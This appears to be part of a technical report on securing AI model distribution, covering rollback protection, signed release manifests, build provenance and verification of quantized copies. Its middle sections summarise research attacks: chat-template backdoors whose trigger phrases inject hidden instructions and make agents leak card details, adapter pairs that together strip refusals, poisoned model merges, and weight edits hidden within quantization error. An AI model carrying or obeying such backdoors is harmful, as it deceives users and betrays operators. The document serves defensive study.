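A hardware counter can expose a restored old record because the counter only goes up. When the client accepts snapshot 41, it raises the counter from 17 to 18 and writes "snapshot 41, counter 18" in its sealed record. If someone restores the old record with "counter 17", the client detects the mismatch with the hardware's 18 and refuses to start. Power may fail between the two writes, so the client also needs a safe way to finish an interrupted update. Many counters support only a limited number of writes, so the client should raise the counter for each new snapshot rather than for each hourly timestamp.

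A counter is tied to one machine, so it doesn't suit servers that a cloud provider replaces every few hours very well. It works better for devices that other people physically control, such as phones, cars or equipment at a customer's site. Some devices record the minimum accepted version by burning tiny fuses in the chip. This is irreversible, so publishers should use it only to block versions of low-level software that they are certain they will never need again.

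### A rollback check that always passed

Software can include a rollback check that does nothing. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw found in 2022 in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF. When go-tuf updated any role other than the root, it ignored the files it had previously trusted and compared the new version number with a default of zero, so a client that had accepted snapshot 41 would then accept snapshot 39. It also saved timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before checking the versions of the files they referred to. The flaw was rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and upgrading was the only remedy.

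Ordinary use wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the signatures were genuine, honest servers always sent higher version numbers, and every update succeeded. Dimitrov (2022) fixed the problem in version 0.3.0 by having the client load its previously trusted files before starting an update.

A test that would have caught the flaw has to use an old file that is correct in every other way:

1. Let the client update normally to snapshot 41, then close it completely, so that it has to rely on what it saved to disk.
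2. Offer it the genuine timestamp and snapshot 39, both with valid signatures and expiry dates in the future. If they have expired, the client may reject them for that reason and pass the test with a broken rollback check.
3. Confirm that the client reports an error.
4. Confirm that its stored snapshot number is still 41, which would reveal a client that saves files before checking them.
5. Offer snapshot 42 and confirm that the client accepts it, since a client that rejects everything would also pass the earlier steps.

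The test should be repeated after the client's stored timestamp has expired. *Testing Tricky Edge Cases in a TUF Client* (Atanasova, 2022) describes such a test for TUF's Python reference implementation. The client updates on day 0 and stores a timestamp that expires on day 7. The test then moves the clock to a date between day 7 and day 21, offers another timestamp, and verifies that the client compares its version number with that of the expired timestamp. An expired timestamp can't show what is current, but it is still good evidence of what the client has already seen, and a client that discarded it would lose its rollback protection whenever it went too long without updating.

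Auditors should test a third case, the freeze described earlier, by continuing to send the same timestamp until after it expires and confirming that the client raises an alarm.

Developers can use *tuf-conformance*, a set of tests that can run against any TUF client through a small wrapper, instead of writing all their own tests. It is designed to check whether each update succeeded, which files the client now trusts and which ones it requested. A talk at SigstoreCon (2024) reported that the test suites for TUF and Sigstore clients had helped uncover security vulnerabilities.

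### Who protects models this way

No model hub appears to use TUF for the models it hosts. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own root, so software that checks keyless model signatures often already contains a TUF client. That client keeps the list of trusted Sigstore services current, but it doesn't check whether the model weights are current.

One obstacle for a public hub is the size of TUF's snapshot file. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF on Python's public library collection, they gave each of its 8,000 or so libraries a separate role. The snapshot was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and changed whenever any developer released a new version. At the same size per repository, Hugging Face's 3 million model repositories would need a snapshot of about 560 megabytes, or 170 megabytes compressed. TUF now lets a hub leave out some of this data and group files into bins.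 With 16,384 bins, each would cover about 180 repositories, and the snapshot would shrink to around 3 megabytes. The hub would normally sign the bins itself, so an intruder at the hub could list false files. Clients should therefore check the publisher's own OMS signature to confirm that a model is genuine, and use the hub's TUF files to check that it is current.

The nearest equivalent in wide use is probably in Google's Chrome browser, which downloads a small language model called Gemini Nano to users' computers. According to Chrome (2025), the browser checks for new weights when it starts and for new adapters every day. Each update of the weights is a complete download, and the browser keeps using the old model until the new one is ready. A browser left open for three weeks may therefore go that long without checking for new weights, though it would still check for new adapters.

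Google's updaters protect such checks differently from TUF. In Chromium's *Client Update Protocol (CUP)*, the client has the server's public key built in, and the server signs each response together with the request that prompted it, which guarantees that the response is fresh. If an attacker replays yesterday's "no update available", the client rejects it because the signature covers yesterday's request. According to Chromium's documentation of the update system, the files themselves can come from ordinary web servers or content networks. Gemini Nano probably arrives through this system, which would protect it from replay by an attacker on the network.

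CUP is simpler than TUF and doesn't depend on the client's clock. But it needs a server that can sign a response to every request, so mirrors can't answer in its place and the signing key has to be online. An intruder who controls that server can tell clients that old weights are current. CUP also has no expiry dates, so a client whose checks are blocked needs its own rule for when to raise an alarm. This design suits a company that runs both the server and the client software, as Google does, but it wouldn't work for a publisher whose models reach strangers through several hubs.

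On Android, Google's *Private Compute Services* fetches updated machine-learning models. It also offers a protected download, which uses a transparency log to check that a file is an official Google file. An old official file would presumably still be in the log, so preventing a rollback would also require checking a version number or an expiry date.

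## Keeping weights, adapters, tokenizer, template and runtime matched

A client can check that every file is genuine and current and still load a combination that nobody has tested. TUF's snapshot role doesn't prevent this, because it shows which files a repository offered at the same moment, and a publisher may offer weights 6 and weights 7 side by side for months. If adapter 3 is on the same list, a client can load it with weights 6 and pass every check, even if nobody has tested the two together.

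### How genuine parts fail together

An adapter's effect depends on the weights it is applied to. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added several public adapters at once to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One adapter was offered for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3. It still changed the model's behaviour, but not usefully. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 21.7 percentage points with the unchecked adapters and by 9.2 after the researchers removed the faulty ones. They attribute almost all of the difference to that adapter.

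They also randomly sampled 80 public adapters and found a base-model mismatch in 66% of those that would load. Some of these probably work well on their own base, so the figure shows how easily a client can pick the wrong adapter rather than how many adapters are broken.

Even a modest update to the base model can make an adapter perform worse. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 further on four kinds of text in turn and attached an adapter made for the original. The adapter did worse on every updated model than on the original, though still better than no adapter. Operators could easily overlook a partial loss like this. A larger upgrade is often safer in this respect, because the old adapter won't fit a new base with different layers or matrix sizes.

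An old tokenizer can also run with new weights. If the publisher inserted a token at position 5,000 when it trained weights 7, and dropped a rare one from the end to keep the list the same length, the old tokenizer would give every later token a number one too low. The model would produce nonsense and someone would soon notice. The mismatch would be harder to notice if the publisher only turned an unused entry into a marker that separates the operator's instructions from documents a user pastes in. The old tokenizer would break that marker into ordinary characters. The model would answer most questions normally, but it would have lost a signal it relies on to tell instructions from documents.

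Safety training can depend on the template too. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares ways to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning has removed them. With three existing methods, 40% to 70% of attacks still succeeded when the prompt format didn't match the one used for the repair. A client that runs repaired weights with an old template could therefore lose much of the restored protection.

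### Poisoned chat templates

The template runs before the model on every request, so whoever controls it can add instructions that the user never sees. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* using GGUF, a format that packs quantized weights, tokenizer and template into one file. They added fewer than ten lines to the template without changing the weights. If a chosen everyday phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template.

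The experiment covered eighteen models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. With the original template and no phrase, the models got 89.6% right on average. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. Together they cut accuracy to 14.8%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address of the attacker's choosing. Models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was unencoded and 67% when it was encoded, and never without the trigger.

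Changing the runtime didn't help. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp results on average.

The attack also worked on agents, which can use tools. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that contained the trigger, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether agents obey planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model ran out of room while reasoning or thought only about the user's task, not because it recognised the attack. AgentDojo's own defence made no measurable difference, because it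 filters material that arrives from outside and the template had already put the attack's text among the trusted instructions.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned file the researchers document, because they look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. This is a practical concern, since the Mir2k attackers also hid their attack in a template.

Comparing a template with the official one would expose the extra lines, but Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. The objection is weaker for a single company, which can approve its own customised template and record the digest. It may also be weaker for a hub, because Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files they counted on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could plausibly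 review each of those templates once and flag any new one.

If a company relies on a template with added safety instructions, a distributor can remove that protection by sending the publisher's unmodified official template instead. In the same study, safety instructions in the template and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) together raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%.

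### Adapters that are harmless alone

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes pairs of adapters that behave well separately but disable a model's refusals when a client loads both. In the main experiment, one adapter rewrites text in another style and the other helps with mathematics. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. With both loaded, it complied with 100% according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. Llama 3 8B's compliance rate with both loaded reached 98.2%. The requests needed no special wording, and the models still answered harmless questions normally.

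These figures probably overstate the attack's success somewhat, because the adapters were trained using other requests from AdvBench. The attack succeeded less often on a second test set, HarmBench, but the pattern was the same. Signatures would not help, because the attacker publishes both adapters and can sign them.

Related attacks work on whole models that users merge into one. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built backdoored models from apparently benign components and called for security audits of the entire merging process. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that the merged result gave harmful answers to 71.9–85.4% of malicious prompts, compared with 1.9–24.0% for merges of the unaltered models. They are generous in describing their altered models as comparable in safety to the originals. One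 altered Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 26.3% of the time, up from 3.1%, so a careful test of that model alone would have caught it.

A hub can't test every combination in advance. If it hosts 10,000 adapters for one base model, there are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. At a minute per pair, testing them all would take one machine 95 years or a thousand machines five weeks, and there are also about 167 billion sets of three. The client only needs to test the combination it intends to run.

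### A runtime fault that took a month to fix

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. No attacker was involved.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but needed longer to extend it to other companies' platforms. The second fault, a bad setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

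The third came from the runtime's arithmetic. Claude chooses each token from a list of the most probable ones. The model computed these probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the best one was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed it, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

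Anthropic found that its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 questions right, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers. Even if the model gets all eight of those wrong, its score falls by only about 0.6 points on average, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

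Nothing in the account suggests that the weights changed, so their digests would have matched throughout. Signing the complete release wouldn't have prevented the faults either, because Anthropic deployed the changes itself, but it might have shortened the search for their causes. Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes. Storing a release number and server configuration with each response would have given engineers a starting point for that search.

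### One signed statement for the whole release

The remedy for mismatched parts is a **release statement**, a signed manifest that also covers the runtime and lists the combinations a client may run. For the invented release, it might look like this:

```
release 7
parts
  weights-7       root digest      6d2e...
  config-7        sha256           07fa...
  tokenizer-7     sha256           b93a...
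  template-7      sha256           c2d8...
  adapter-3       sha256           5be0...
  runtime-12      container image  e815...
permitted combinations
  A   weights-7, config-7, tokenizer-7, template-7, runtime-12
  B   everything in A, plus adapter-3 at strength 1.0
settings
  number format   bf16
  longest input   128,000 tokens
```

The statement includes settings because they can change how the same files behave. When Aharon and colleagues added four sound adapters to Llama 3.1 at full strength, its mathematics score fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. At half strength, it was 70.5%. The files were the same at both strengths, so digests alone would not reveal the difference.

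After the usual signature and TUF checks on the statement, the client hashes the files it is about to load and looks for a permitted combination with exactly those hashes. The software that starts the runtime has to check the runtime's digest, since a malicious runtime could approve itself. If the runtime can load adapters while serving users, the client needs to repeat the check each time one is loaded.

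The table assumes that the publisher also signed each part separately and that the previous release had its own statement.

| What the distributor sends | Do separate signatures pass? | Does the release statement reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 6 with the other current parts | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter 2 with weights 7 | Yes | Yes |
| The tokenizer from the previous release | Yes | Yes |
| A poisoned template | Only if the client doesn't check the template | Yes |
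| Runtime 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter 3 plus another publisher's genuine adapter | Yes | Yes, because no permitted combination contains both |
| Weights 7 without adapter 3 | Yes | No, because combination A allows it |
| The whole previous release with its old statement | Yes | No, but TUF's check for the current statement does |
| Runtime 12 on a machine with a faulty driver | Yes | No, unless the statement also covers drivers |

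A missing adapter is easy to overlook. If adapter 3 contains a safety fix, the publisher should remove combination A. Otherwise, a distributor can undo the fix by withholding the adapter.

For GGUF files, the statement should also include a separate digest for the template. A company can then approve a template change without treating the weights as new, and an auditor can see whether the template or the weights differ.

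When the parts come from different publishers, the company that runs them has to sign the statement, because only it knows the full combination. Adapter makers can help if they identify the base model by digest instead of name. Clients may not be asking for this now. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 48.8% of publishers called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, but only 25.0% of reusers did.

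### How cars and phones handle it

A modern car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and they can fail if their software versions don't fit together. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Uptane*, extended TUF to deal with this. They describe an attacker who has no keys but shows different bundles of genuine updates to different computers in the same car. (They call this a "mixed-bundles" attack, and reserve "mix-and-match" for an attacker who has stolen keys and can sign a bad bundle.)

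Uptane divides the decision about what a car installs between two signers. Suppliers or the carmaker sign the software images. A separate signer, the director, looks up which computers a car contains and signs instructions that tie each computer's serial number to the digest of the image it should install. The more capable computers accept an image only if both sets of signed files list the same digest. Someone who steals only the director's key can make these computers install an incompatible combination of genuine images but can't give them malware. Simpler computers check only the director's instructions, so they are exposed to malware if the thief also controls the car's main computer.

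A company that serves models could copy this arrangement. Publishers would sign the parts, and the company's deployment service would sign instructions for each server. An intruder who took over the deployment service could choose a bad combination but could not introduce false weights. The service could write each server's instructions as needed instead of listing every possible combination in advance, but someone would still have to test the combinations it used.

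Uptane also covers updates that stop halfway. Each computer signs a report of what it has installed, and the director compares the reports with its instructions. A model server can have the same problem if a download fails after weights 7 arrive but before adapter 3 does. Uptane recommends extra storage so that a computer can keep its working image until the new one is complete. A server can do the same by downloading the new release into a separate folder and switching only after every part passes its checks. For a model the size of Kimi K3, this could require 3.1 terabytes of storage instead of 1.56.

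Apple used a simpler rule for the language model built into its devices. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of its training kit worked with a specific range of operating-system versions, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the kit. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes, so Apple told developers to keep them on a server and have each device download only the matching one.

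This rule prevents the silent mismatch that Aharon and colleagues found, but it makes developers dependent on the vendor. An app built around an adapter can be left with no permitted combination. The last version of the kit doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems, and when a developer asked for a new one on Apple's forum, the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that Apple no longer supported adapters as of that version. Apple gave no reason there, so it's unclear whether strict matching had become too burdensome.

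### What it costs to approve combinations

Much of the value of open models comes from people combining parts freely. A release statement that permits only tested combinations rules out most of that freedom, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

A company that allows any of 40 adapters to run with any of three base model versions and any of four approved runtimes has 40 × 3 × 4 = 480 combinations to test. If each test takes two hours on one graphics processor (GPU), testing them all takes 960 GPU-hours. Each new runtime adds 120 combinations. If the company also lets users load any two adapters together, the 780 possible pairs add 780 × 12 = 9,360 combinations, which take 18,720 GPU-hours to test.

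The company can reduce the number of combinations by giving up flexibility it doesn't need. Running each adapter only on the base it was made for cuts the 480 combinations to 160, and also keeping two runtimes instead of four cuts them to 80. The company can then approve pairs of adapters one at a time, when a customer asks.

A provider that ties its adapters to one base has to retrain them when the base changes. Xu and colleagues estimate that a provider with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them all, at four hours each. Their method reuses the old adapters and reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested. The retrained adapters have new digests, so the provider still has to test and approve each one.

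Some adapters can't be listed in advance. *Heirloom* (2026) describes phones that start with an adapter from the vendor and train it further on the owner's history. With Qwen3-1.7B, this produces a 35-megabyte file that exists only on that phone, and the vendor never sees it. The release statement could permit any adapter that the phone trained on weights 7 and signed with a key held on the phone. This would stop the phone from loading the adapter on weights 8 by mistake, but nobody would have tested the adapter's effect on the model's safety.

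For a company's own servers, a reasonable compromise is to enforce the release statement wherever a model handles customers' data or can use tools, and to let researchers combine parts freely on isolated machines. If they find a useful combination, the company can test it and add a line for it to the next release statement.

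## Showing how weights and quantized copies were made

A release statement lists exactly which files belong together, and its signature shows who approved them, but neither shows how the files were made. If someone had tampered with the training code behind weights 7, or with the script that converted them for release, the publisher would have signed the altered weights without knowing.

### The signed SolarWinds updates

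SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Intruders got into the system that turned Orion's source code into finished updates. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code in October 2019. By February 2020 the intruders were using malware called Sunspot to insert a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the malware waited for the build server to start compiling Orion, then replaced one source file with a malicious version. The malware also had safeguards to avoid build errors that might have alerted the developers.

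SolarWinds signed software updates that contained a backdoor. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* says the backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code and concludes that the intruders probably inserted it before signing. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* reports that SolarWinds signed several such updates between March and May 2020 and offered them on its website. A client could have confirmed that the signer was right, the digest matched and the version was current, and still have installed the backdoor.

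### Provenance and SLSA's build levels

**Provenance** is an attestation that records what built an artifact, by what process and from which inputs. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades how far a client can rely on provenance. Version 1.2 has four build levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
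| L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned and incomplete | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

The client has to know what the provenance should contain. For runtime 12, it might expect the official source repository, the release branch, the normal build steps and a particular build platform. If an attacker used the same platform to build from a modified copy of the code, the provenance would have the wrong source address but a valid signature, so a client that checked only the signature would accept it.

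Provenance at L1 or L2 would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The Sunspot malware replaced a source file during the build, so the provenance could have listed the correct source code. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes a similar attack, in which a malicious build waits on a shared machine for another build and swaps its source files. L3 prevents this by isolating the builds, for example in separate virtual machines. But an intruder who administers the platform may get around the isolation, and SLSA claims only that higher levels make an attack like SolarWinds more difficult.

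Repeating the build on an independent platform would protect better. If the same source always produces the same bytes, a backdoor inserted on one platform makes the two outputs differ. SLSA accepts this method but doesn't require it, because some builds are hard to repeat exactly and companies may not want to give outsiders their source code.

An attack in May 2026 showed that a claimed SLSA level can be misleading. The attackers compromised 42 TanStack packages, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under Mistral AI's name. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers took a login token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign provenance through Sigstore. SLSA says the signatures were valid but the platform had never met L3's isolation requirements, although several reports called the result valid L3 provenance. StepSecurity,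 a security company quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, concluded that provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show whether it behaved as intended. Clients should therefore keep their own list of trusted platforms and the level they trust each one to meet, instead of accepting the level a publisher claims.

### What carries over to a training run

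*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), compares training to a software build. The datasets, training code and framework are the inputs, and the model is the finished package. A training platform can record the digests of those inputs and sign the record under its own identity. If engineers later find a flaw in the framework, they can use the records to identify the affected models.

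Google's signing library could also sign each checkpoint of a long job, so that a job restarted after an interruption would not load a corrupted one. Signed checkpoints might have stopped the sabotage by interns that Maruseac described, if the interns couldn't sign files themselves. Google left the feature off by default because signing large checkpoints causes delays.

L3 is much harder to reach. Training can last for months on specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate. Researchers often run a series of unplanned steps, and some training software lets them add data or code to a running job. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest three ways to record the inputs to training. The strictest is to run the job in a sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs, but every team has to work that way. A company can instead add logging to the software that reads datasets and saves models, but this misses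 anything that reaches the job by another path. The third option is to search the storage system's logs, which cover every file access but are difficult to match to particular models.

Repeating a large training run to check the record would cost about as much as the original, and the result would probably differ, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) instead use trusted hardware and transparency logs in their Atlas framework to protect records made while the pipeline runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a computation without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. The paper warns that verifying the training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Even a perfect proof that someone trained on a particular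 dataset doesn't show that the dataset was harmless.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a product contains, and provenance records how it was made. Two common bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that cover models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. A quantized copy's bill of materials can name the model it came from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA called in 2023 for bills of materials to include AI models and their data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies backed the idea in 2025 and issued guidelines in 2026.

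These lists help a company find every server that uses a flawed library or a withdrawn dataset, but an entry may only repeat what the publisher declared. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved. These labels help auditors because a tool can detect which runtime is installed but usually has to rely on the publisher's account of the training data.

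### A gate that checks claims before use

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that models, adapters, datasets and software packages must pass before a company uses them. The producer supplies two sets of claims:

- **Training claims** list the datasets, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and digests of the logs and outputs. The producer signs them through Sigstore and binds them to the artifact's digest.
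- **Release claims** cover the artifact's name and digest, its file format, any custom code, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs. They use the CycloneDX format.

The gate then works through the following steps:

1. Check the file format, and refuse files that could run code when loaded.
2. Verify any signatures and provenance against the artifact's digest.
3. Scan the packages and model files for malicious code.
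4. Optionally, use results from security tools that watch the artifact run, such as attempts to open network connections.
5. Allow, quarantine or block the artifact, and record the reasons.

An artifact that passes the gate still runs with limited access to the network and files. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what the team needs to fix. If the file starts unexpected programs in a sandbox test, the gate blocks it.

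The gate can inspect the format and scan the files itself, but it can't verify most of the producer's claims about training. A dishonest producer could train on a poisoned dataset, leave it off the list and sign the rest. Some claims, such as the random seeds, appear only as digests, so the gate can detect a later change but can't read the original values. CoSAI points out that clients can stop trusting a signer who made a false claim, but only after someone discovers that it was false.

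Test results can also be genuine but irrelevant. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) ties each result to the digests of its inputs, the policy and the deployment context, and requires a signature from whoever the policy authorises to run that check. Under such a rule, a safety test of weights 7 would no longer count after someone changed the chat template. The producer also couldn't approve its own model if the policy named a separate testing team.

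Tan and colleagues' position paper has no results yet. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files will matter just as much.

### A signed chain from data to output

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes records that continue after the model enters service. This is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and it doesn't imply the IETF's approval. The version of March 2026 describes a chain of five signed records, each containing the digest of the one before:

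1. **Training data.** The producer hashes every document and combines the digests in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs until one digest remains. The record also contains statements about licences and screening for poisoned documents.
2. **Weights.** The producer signs a digest of the weights, together with the model's name, version and architecture.
3. **Quantization**, if any. The record contains the digests of the original and the copy, the quantization method, a digest of the tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
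4. **Deployment.** The operator ties the weights' digest to a signing key for one installation and can attach a hardware report.
5. **Output.** The installation signs each answer along with digests of the prompt and weights, a time and a sequence number.

An auditor can follow the digests from one answer back to the training data. The Merkle tree also lets a producer prove that it listed a particular document without revealing the others. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, the proof needs about 24 digests, or 768 bytes.

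A producer can hide a document by leaving it out of the tree. It could also train on one collection and sign a record of another, since only the producer's claim links the data to the weights. The producer itself fills in the fields stating that all documents are licensed and that screening found no poison. An operator could sign answers with the digest of weights 7 while running weights 6, unless the hardware report prevents it.

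The quantization record is easier to test, because anyone who has the original and quantized weights can recalculate the errors. But matching results don't prove that the named tool made the copy, and an attacker may be able to keep a malicious change within the permitted errors.

### Quantized copies that nobody can check

Most people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, which the original publisher usually hasn't signed. Even if the publisher has perfect records for the original weights, copies made from them don't inherit their SLSA level.

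Quantizing takes far less computation than training, so someone other than the publisher could in principle repeat it and compare the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers disclose enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, the single-file format described earlier, and excluded two that had no weight files. None of the remaining 198 contained enough information to rebuild a file bit for bit.

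The source weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198. This count is generous because it accepts a parent model's weights as the source for a fine-tuned version. Only 111 met a stricter test that required the repository itself to supply a full-precision file. No repository had a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. Nineteen of the model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, gave the version of llama.cpp, the software that made the copy, but none gave the compiler settings.

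### Why the same weights give different copies

The common GGUF formats store weights in superblocks of 256, each divided into smaller blocks. The quantizer replaces each weight with a small whole number and gives each block a scale. Multiplying the number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest error.

That search depends on how the processor rounds. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Others combine the operations and round once, which is called **floating-point contraction**. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it first gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one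 the quantizer picks, and so change the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai quantized one 1.5-billion-parameter model on an ARM computer and an x86 computer, the two main processor types. With default settings, the two computers produced different results in three of the four formats tested. Turning off contraction in the compiler made the results match in all four. In one format, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or about 0.06%. That increase is too small to distinguish from chance, though they measured this effect on only one model.

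A second missing detail was how each tensor, a block of the numbers that make up a model, was quantized. A model card might name the format "Q4_K_M", but the person making the copy may have kept some tensors at higher precision. The format's standard settings don't reproduce these choices, but a rebuilder can copy them from the finished file, which lists them.

To test both details, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories. All four came from one publisher, which disclosed more than most. The researchers used the publisher's calibration files and compared only the weights, not the surrounding metadata, which can include file paths from the publisher's computer.

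| What the rebuilder used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The model card's information | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

On x86, the compiler setting did not change the count because recent versions of llama.cpp already leave contraction off there. Two of the three failures on ARM were trivial, since a single tensor stored zeros in different bytes. The file that failed on both x86 and ARM came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine compiling it. The researchers never found the publisher's exact setup.

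These results are encouraging for recent files, but they come from a publisher chosen for its good disclosure. The researchers also rebuilt two files from the same publisher, both of an IBM Granite model. They didn't test how many of the other repositories could be rebuilt.

### Why the quantizer's signature is not enough

A signature on a quantized copy identifies who made it but doesn't show that the copy is faithful, because a dishonest quantizer could insert a backdoor and sign the altered file. The original publisher's signature doesn't show this either, since it covers different bytes. To check the copy, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

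When honest copies differ because of rounding, a verifier has to tolerate some differences, and that leaves too much room for an attacker. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes among the 1.1 billion weights stored in the main 4-bit format of their test model. Random changes may do little, but carefully chosen ones can alter an answer. By changing only the numbers for one token, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change stayed below their detection threshold. The attack worked on two of three prompts. They point out that the error limits for each layer in an August revision of Sharif's draft could miss this kind of edit too.

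The **calibration file**, also called an importance matrix, records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. The quantization software uses it to decide where to reduce errors. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text and the same version of llama.cpp, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishing the sample text is therefore not enough, and whoever quantizes the model also has to publish the original calibration file and include its digest in the signed record.

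### A procedure for checking a quantized copy

Liu and Tsai's protocol adapts the idea of independent software builds:

1. The original publisher signs the weights, for example with OMS.
2. The quantizer makes the copy with a recorded version of llama.cpp and contraction turned off.
3. The quantizer signs a manifest that ties the copy to the digest of the full-precision file, the recipe for each tensor, the digest of the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer, template and other metadata. It publishes the full-precision and calibration files too.
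4. Independent rebuilders download these inputs, check their digests, repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published copy.
5. Each rebuilder signs its result, whether a match or a mismatch, and adds it to a transparency log.
6. The client verifies the manifest, hashes its own copy and looks for results from rebuilders it trusts. It doesn't need to rebuild anything.

The rebuilders should also check the step before quantization. The "full-precision file" is usually the quantizer's own conversion of the publisher's weights into GGUF, so a dishonest quantizer could alter the weights there and then quantize them faithfully. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one repository and got identical bytes, but didn't test any others.

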